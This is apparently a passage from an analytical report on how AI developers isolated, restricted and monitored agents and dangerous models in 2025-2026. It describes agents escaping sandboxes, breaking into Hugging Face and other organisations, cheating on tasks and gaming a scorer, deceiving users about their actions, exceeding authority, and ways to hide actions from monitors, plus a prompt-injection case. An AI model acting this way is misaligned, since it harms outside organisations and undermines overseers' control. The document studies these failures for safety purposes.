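Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or a separate virtual machine for only nine of the 30 agents. Seven of the 13 agents sold to businesses to automate their work came with optional safeguards but no documented sandboxing or containment. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

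The limits varied even among products with similar abilities. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, worked on its own once the user gave it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandboxing for Comet. Security researchers found several prompt injection attacks against it, including one in which text on a malicious web page could act as a command.

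Some developers also released agents that, unlike OpenAI's 2023 browser, did not openly identify themselves to websites. The maker of one agent, Browser Use, advertised that it could get past systems designed to block automated visitors and browse "like a human". Six of the 30 agents identified themselves to websites in ways that made them look like an ordinary person using Chrome.

These figures are limited evidence about isolation, because developers may have used sandboxes without documenting them. Only four of the developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to correct the entries. The Index also cannot show what share of AI products are connected, because it excluded any system that could not act on a computer. It does show that by the end of 2025, buyers of many leading agents could not find out from public documents whether the agent ran in a sandbox.

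### Tools that act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 agent tools that programmers published for use with MCP between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the model. The last group, which he calls action tools, includes tools that edit files, send emails, move money or control a browser.

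He used downloads to estimate the popularity of about 42,500 of the tools. Action tools rose from 27% of this estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software development accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as editing documents, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly.

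In Stein's data, customers also made connections before the developers did. Someone published an unofficial MCP connector for Google Calendar on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its Claude chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. The unofficial connector came four months before Anthropic's tool and eight months before OpenAI's, much as the API argument about plugins would predict.

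AI systems increasingly help to build the connections too. In January 2025, 6% of new MCP servers, the programs that package these tools, showed signs of AI assistance. By February 2026, 62% did. This assistance makes it easier to add another connection, although a programmer may still decide what the tool should do and who can use it.

The rise from 27% to 65% supports one part of the forecast, that people would move from systems that inform them to systems that act for them. It does not measure internet access, because an agent that edits a file on an offline computer is using an action tool, while one that searches the live web is using a tool for reading. The figures are based on downloads from public collections, so they do not measure how often people run the tools, and they omit the private tools that companies build.

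### Who approves the actions

Many agents ask the user for approval before they act. This leaves the decision with a person and so keeps the agent closer to a tool AI, but it does not isolate the agent, which can affect the outside world once the user approves. If Gwern was right about bottlenecks, users should tire of approving actions and stop doing it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records from Claude Code, which by default asks permission for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping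 in when something went wrong.

Turn lengths suggest that most people still let the agent work only briefly on its own. Half of all turns, the periods of work between a user's messages, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thought that better models only partly explained it.

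The study also looked at almost a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

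These reassuring numbers are very uncertain. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and staff who checked its work found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The company could not see what its customers' software did with a call afterwards, or reliably tell a real action from a test. The figures also cover only one developer's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually check a program by running it before they rely on it.

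Six months later Anthropic changed the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would no longer ask for routine approval. A separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. On 22 October Anthropic said that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default the following week.

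Anthropic argued that users had come to approve requests out of habit, with little thought. They approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that skipped the requests. A high approval rate would be sensible if nearly every request were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a study of coding, and in each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The checking program blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

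The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage anything they owned, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the change. It reported that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more sets of code changes, although those customers may have been more productive anyway.

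The experiment and the sales argument fit Gwern's account of why people get removed from the process. They also cast doubt on the approval rules that the table lists among the limits. If users behave at all like the testers, those rules prevented far fewer dangerous actions than they seemed to, and Anthropic gave up little protection by removing them. But the replacement let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

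## What developers did with models they had declared dangerous

From July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic developed a series of models that they thought might help people make biological weapons or break into well-defended computers. They mostly limited who could use these models and what the models would do when asked. They seldom cut the models off from networks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe harms, defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises such safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The standard is how much risk remains, so OpenAI can try to meet it with filters, vetting and monitoring as well as isolation.

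| Model | Danger declared | What it could reach | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Live web, users' connected accounts, code execution with a restricted network | Subscribers to three ChatGPT plans |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Files and code; the internet if the user allowed it | Codex customers, with vetting for risky security work |
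| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in major software | Unclear | Anthropic's staff and vetted partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Agent tools in ChatGPT and Codex | General customers; advanced security work for a few testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved September 2026 | Misreports its actions and exceeds its authority | Planned for ChatGPT and Codex | No customers |
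| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Available through Codex and the API | Selected security customers |

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's ability to use websites with a tool for long research tasks. It could browse the live web, run code in a terminal and read a user's files through services such as Google Drive. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* records that OpenAI rolled the agent out to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers.

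OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the agent's abilities and safety tests, rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it decided to treat the agent as High because a series of small improvements had brought its models close to the threshold.

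Web access was part of what made the agent more dangerous. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested it, found it better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model on tasks that depended on gathering sources, and about as good on tasks that depended little on this. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent in this comparison. The testers still thought its research ability would be particularly useful to a malicious person. Cutting off the web would have reduced the declared danger, but it would also have removed most of what the product did.

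OpenAI instead restricted what its model would say about biology. It trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be misused. One program scanned all traffic for biological content and sent any it found to a second program, which checked whether the answer was safe to show the user. In OpenAI's tests, the first program caught 96% of biological content, and the second caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI also banned users who seemed to be trying to create a biological threat.

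OpenAI isolated the agent in some respects. It limited the agent's terminal to GET requests for images and certain datasets, and turned off ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI listed both measures as protection against prompt injection rather than biological misuse, and said it might revisit them. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index later recorded that the agent could use past chats and stored memories, though its terminal still had limited network access.

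The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent* criticised OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment, the danger that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. A company that thinks only about misuse has less reason to consider isolating its models.

In August 2025 OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5, its new general model, the same High rating in biology, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. Later models in the series kept that rating. From then on, OpenAI's everyday products included models that it treated as dangerous, so the version of the forecast about everyday products and the version about dangerous models cover some of the same models.

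### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, and for the first time treated a release as having High cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its tests, which used hacking puzzles, flawed web applications and a simulated network. OpenAI said the tests were too artificial to prove that the model was High but that it could no longer rule this out.

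Codex's network settings stayed much as they had been since June 2025, with the cloud version offline unless the user turned on internet access. On a user's own computer, the agent ran commands in a sandbox, but if a command failed there, the user could let the agent rerun it outside the sandbox with full access.

OpenAI said it dropped its original ban on internet access because users told it they "understand these risks and want the flexibility" to choose. The risks it listed (prompt injection, leaked credentials and code with licence restrictions) fall mostly on the user. A model that can automate cyberattacks also endangers other people, and the user cannot accept that risk on their behalf.

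OpenAI responded to the cyber rating by limiting what the model would do and for whom. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, used programs to look for suspicious activity, and set up an invitation-only scheme for security researchers who needed a more permissive model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that OpenAI could send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. Users not suspected of an attack could still connect the new model to the internet.

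### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic published a system card for the model but did not make it commercially available, which was a first for the company, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Outside the company, only members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Amazon Web Services, could use it, and only for defensive security.

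Anthropic placed looser restrictions on these partners than on the public. Programs monitored for misuse but did not block the partners' requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the system card. Anthropic had also deployed an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to the companion notes in *Claude Mythos Preview*.

It is less clear what the model could contact while it worked. Finding and exploiting flaws requires running code, but partners could do that on an offline machine. The release is therefore good evidence that the developer strictly limited who could use the model, but weak evidence about whether the model was isolated.

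Anthropic then extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* reports that in June Anthropic released a new model in two configurations. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, while ordinary paying customers got Fable 5, which had additional safeguards. Anthropic says it developed the Fable models, which block or limit work in risky areas, to release abilities like those of Mythos Preview more broadly. It was therefore selling such abilities to the general public about two months after deciding that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release.

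Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came later in the year, also share an underlying model. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2's scores on web research and computer use, so it evidently expects customers to use the model as a connected agent.

The US government also used export controls to interrupt access to Mythos 5 until officials approved its return for a set of US organisations. Like Anthropic's vetting, these controls limited who could use the model.

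### Anthropic's policy on pausing

In February 2026, shortly before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mythos Preview was the first model with a system card under the new version of the policy, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

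The policy change is only indirect evidence for the forecast, because pausing development and isolating a model are separate decisions. It does show a developer reasoning much like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, where the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Withholding Mythos Preview was a weak test of the new policy, because the model led the published benchmark comparisons and Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. A harder test would come if Anthropic finished an equally dangerous model after a rival had finished its own.

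### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the forecast, because OpenAI rated it Critical and said it was worried about the model's own conduct as well as its users'. OpenAI first announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It then paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it also required isolated test environments and restricted the model's access to tools and networks. This is the clearest case of a developer tightening a model's isolation because it thought the model was dangerous.

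OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra built an attack that started when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

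OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to include approved defenders later. The general version refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round its cyberattack restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI relied on training and monitoring programs to guard against Astra's own misconduct. The programs check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop the task if they detect something that looks unauthorised. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API ends. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

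Monitoring leaves the channels open and relies on catching misuse, so it is safest when the model rarely attempts any. OpenAI tested how often its models would do so in a simulation based on a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through other people's software, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities for misconduct. Together they suggest that a model can learn to avoid the kind of misconduct its developer has already seen without becoming safer in general.

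Rohin Shah had guessed in 2022 that laboratories intended to isolate a system during training and connect it at deployment. OpenAI treated Astra roughly this way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a similar sequence for the company's models. OpenAI would contain them in sandboxes during research, monitor them closely during internal use, and protect against misuse and misalignment after release.

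### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to deceive users about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint adds that it used outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

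Part of the problem was how the model used its tools, so OpenAI could in principle have sold a version without any. But it had designed the model to finish long tasks with little human help, so a version that only answered questions would have been worth much less. OpenAI's desire for a model that could work independently may also have contributed to the fault. The company had to choose between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from doing things nobody had authorised.

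OpenAI gave up this release just before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially good publicity. The decision counts against the cruder idea that a company will release anything it can sell. However, it only limited access to the model, which is not boxing. OpenAI also intended to train the model further and base new GPT-6 models on it, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

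### More dangerous models for trusted customers

OpenAI restricted who could use its specialised security models but did not isolate the models. On 10 August, three days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer networks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate programs that block cyber requests. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to find unknown flaws and develop attacks on them.

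Customers needed separate approval for the Red model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists web search, a command line, computer control and MCP connections among the tools they could then give it. According to OpenAI figures that Kelly reports on a software vendor's blog, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced attack requests, while the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Removing the separate blocking programs from Sol raised its rate to 2.0%, so the Blue tier gave defenders almost no extra help with these requests.

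OpenAI repeated this approach in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that OpenAI limited the model to a small number of approved customers out of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI expected to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

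Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists continuous monitoring and a list of approved network addresses for high-risk tools among the safeguards. The address list is a form of isolation if it restricts which machines the model can contact, but another access limit if it restricts where customers can connect from. In a test designed to induce the model to exceed its task, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is about seven violations in 10,000 attempts instead of about 550. Ordinary work should create fewer such situations than the test, but a single violation by a model this capable could do serious damage.

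### Two interpretations

Pessimists can argue that even when developers declared a model dangerous, they did not isolate it. OpenAI judged that Astra could break into hardened systems without human help, and within weeks was selling it as an agent. A High rating in biology became normal for OpenAI's main products. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but soon sold similar abilities to the public behind filters. Apart from GPT-6.1 Astra, these cases ended with more people using the dangerous abilities or models built on them. The restrictions on ChatGPT agent's terminal and the offline default in Codex are weaker exceptions than they look, because they protected users from hijacking and leaks, and OpenAI did not introduce either in response to the model's declared danger.

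Moderates can reply that the restrictions were real and addressed the harm that the developer had identified. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon needs instructions, and an offline model could supply many of them, so filtering the answers tackles that problem more directly than closing the network does. Vetting customers is also a sensible way to keep a hacking tool from criminals. The restrictions tended to grow with the danger, from filters on a widely sold agent in 2025 to delayed, restricted and cancelled releases in 2026. They were also more than public relations, because they hindered legitimate customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly available models with the safeguards removed.

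The moderates have the better case on misuse. Isolation would have been a poor remedy for much of the danger from misuse, so the lack of isolation is weak evidence that developers were reckless. This argument does not refute the dangerous-model version of the forecast, which does not depend on developers' reasons for not isolating their models.

The pessimists have a stronger case where the developer feared what the model itself might do, because isolation is the obvious precaution against that. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of this fear, but released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber because it believed that training and monitoring had reduced the danger enough. A careful developer could end a model's isolation once it had dealt with the danger, so the pessimists' case depends largely on whether OpenAI was right. OpenAI's evidence came largely from its own tests, and the UK AI Security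 Institute's results for Astra give reason to doubt that those tests were enough.

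## Whether training and testing were kept isolated

Developers usually meant to keep their riskiest tests off the internet, but in 2026 they repeatedly failed. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of several outside organisations, and in one case more than six months passed before anyone noticed. Ordinary care would have prevented some of these failures, and those support the test-environment version of the forecast more than the others do.

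| Incident | What the testers intended | What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security tests, July | No internet access | Agents exploited unknown software flaws | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | No live internet access | Network filtering had a gap | An agent sent at least 18 questions to an outside chatbot |
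| Anthropic security tests, from January | No internet access | The connection was open by mistake | Break-ins at several outside organisations |
| UK AI Security Institute tests, reported 4 August | Live internet access | Models took actions that nobody had authorised | The institute found no harm |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet. But they could install software packages through an internal service, and they used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online and leave messages for one another. Most of the activity came from an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

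The agents then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for its internal systems. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

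According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The agents were mostly looking for answers to tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators sent to OpenAI by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the unauthorised message board. They worked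 out how to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the result. OpenAI says this effort was wasted because its scoring program did not make the check they were trying to pass. Agents that rarely give up will try a sandbox's defences far more often than agents that stop when stuck, so a sandbox that was adequate for earlier models may not contain more persistent ones.

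OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the flaws were new, but there had been warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent messaging other agents and getting forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents were online again. The managers who dealt with the July failure did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

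OpenAI also had programs that monitored its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the flaws in advance, but it had evidence that agents were getting out. The incident therefore supports both the forecast and the older claim that AI can escape isolation.

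### The training run of 20 September

Another OpenAI agent got online two months later, this time during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to find information about the author of a blog post by searching an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it used a gap in the network filtering to question a public chatbot. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

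Asking a chatbot for clues is minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's safety case for the training depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The training already penalised this kind of behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were not enough.

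OpenAI later attributed the gap to a configuration error, which careful checking might have caught. But OpenAI had given the agent an offline copy of the web. A developer that connected its models to the internet by default, as Millidge expected in 2023, would have had no reason to do that.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The tests came from Irregular, an outside company. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic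 and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

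In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, so at least some of Irregular's tests were connected to the internet by then.

This is the clearest evidence for the test-environment version of the forecast. The models didn't have to defeat any isolation, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connection before each test or monitoring the logs could have revealed the mistake. But Anthropic did not neglect isolation everywhere. In April it had begun a large effort to secure its own systems, which included blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

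Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because Claude had received false information about its surroundings. It has since revised this view. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended, so isolation would have protected outsiders from a fault in the models that Anthropic had not found.

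Meta has also reported agents getting out of a sandbox during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside organisations, and calls them all escapes. "Escape" describes what OpenAI's agents did better than what Anthropic's did, because Anthropic's used a connection that was already open.

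### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models live internet access. On 4 August it reported that some had taken unauthorised actions online. Cross reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Axios counts 19 such actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and attributes most to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had turned off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards for the tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found that the model had not escaped its sandbox or caused harm outside it.

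The testers had not tried to cut the models off from the internet, so no isolation failed here. The tests support the forecast only by showing that even a body concerned with safety may give internet access to a capable model whose safeguards it has removed. That choice is defensible, because an offline test cannot fully show how a model behaves online. The forecast was also about developers, and the institute is not one, although developers let it test their models. Anthropic's newer rules for outside testers still allow online tests of unreleased models if Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its agreed scope.

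### Air gaps and internet access in training

Critics can fault OpenAI for testing its models' hacking skills on machines with a route to the internet when it could have used an air gap. One reply is that large models need a lot of specialised hardware, which companies keep in shared data centres and reach over networks. OpenAI's sandboxes are also virtual computers in the cloud. A fully air-gapped test would need its own set of this hardware with a copy of the model on it. Another reply is that useful tests need software from outside. If an agent cannot install an ordinary package, it may fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the testers will underestimate how dangerous it is.

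Hardware requirements make air gaps expensive, but a sandbox can communicate with a model in a data centre without any route to the wider internet. Anthropic now asks outside testers to work this way by default, to allow a connection only to the model's own interface, and to check the setup before every test.

The need for outside software is not a strong reason to keep agents connected to the internet either. OpenAI's own Codex could install a user's packages and then cut the connection before the agent started work. A laboratory could likewise stock a library of packages in advance and disconnect it from the internet. Some agents would then lack a package they needed, but that seems a minor drawback when the task is to break into systems.

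An air gap would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have attacked machines on their own side of it. In July they took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, the kind of danger that Babcock and his colleagues described in 2016.

In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares state that developers do not give models internet access during training. This is broadly right about the stage in which a model learns to predict stored text, but too sweeping for the later stage in which it practises tasks. OpenAI wrote that it disabled internet access for "some tasks", and that it had not enabled it in "many of the environments" used to train the models involved in the July incident, which implies that other tasks had access. OpenAI had also trained versions of WebGPT on the live web years earlier. The September task fits the supplement's description because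 it used an offline copy of the web, so practice evidently varied between tasks even within OpenAI.

### The pauses

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company then decided separately when each kind of work could safely resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

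OpenAI also introduced a time limit for responding to serious alerts. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that staff should pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the limit applied to the alert on 20 September, staff missed it by about two hours.

After that incident, which came less than three weeks after the release of Astra, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, and abandoned training of the model involved. It then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed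 these problems and resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI now bars internet access when training these models.

OpenAI said only that the tests of the repaired systems had found no way online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring. The tests could still have found a difficult route, or an easy one that set off an alarm. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

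Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed its own tests, those run by outsiders, and most of the training. Some high-risk training tasks were still on hold, pending staff review or an updated monitoring program.

Both companies had therefore resumed training and testing before December 2026, with stricter isolation than in the spring. The pauses delayed their work and cost them money, which is evidence that they took isolation seriously once it had failed. But OpenAI's second pause lasted only 11 days, and outsiders have not confirmed that the company's repairs will keep working.

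### What incident reports cannot show

The public record depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Hugging Face detected the July attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it entirely quiet, but two of Anthropic's victims learned of their break-ins only because Anthropic told them. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and an incident of lost control is not necessarily a successful attack.

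Other totals are larger. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. These are counts of different things, and many of the episodes may have nothing to do with isolation. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

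Anthropic's first review comes closest to giving a rate of failed isolation. It found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but this figure leaves out runs that were online by mistake and did no damage. The review also missed the set of runs that contained the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as serious as the four it knew about. That is reassuring about the damage its models did, but it does not show how often they had an unintended route to the internet.

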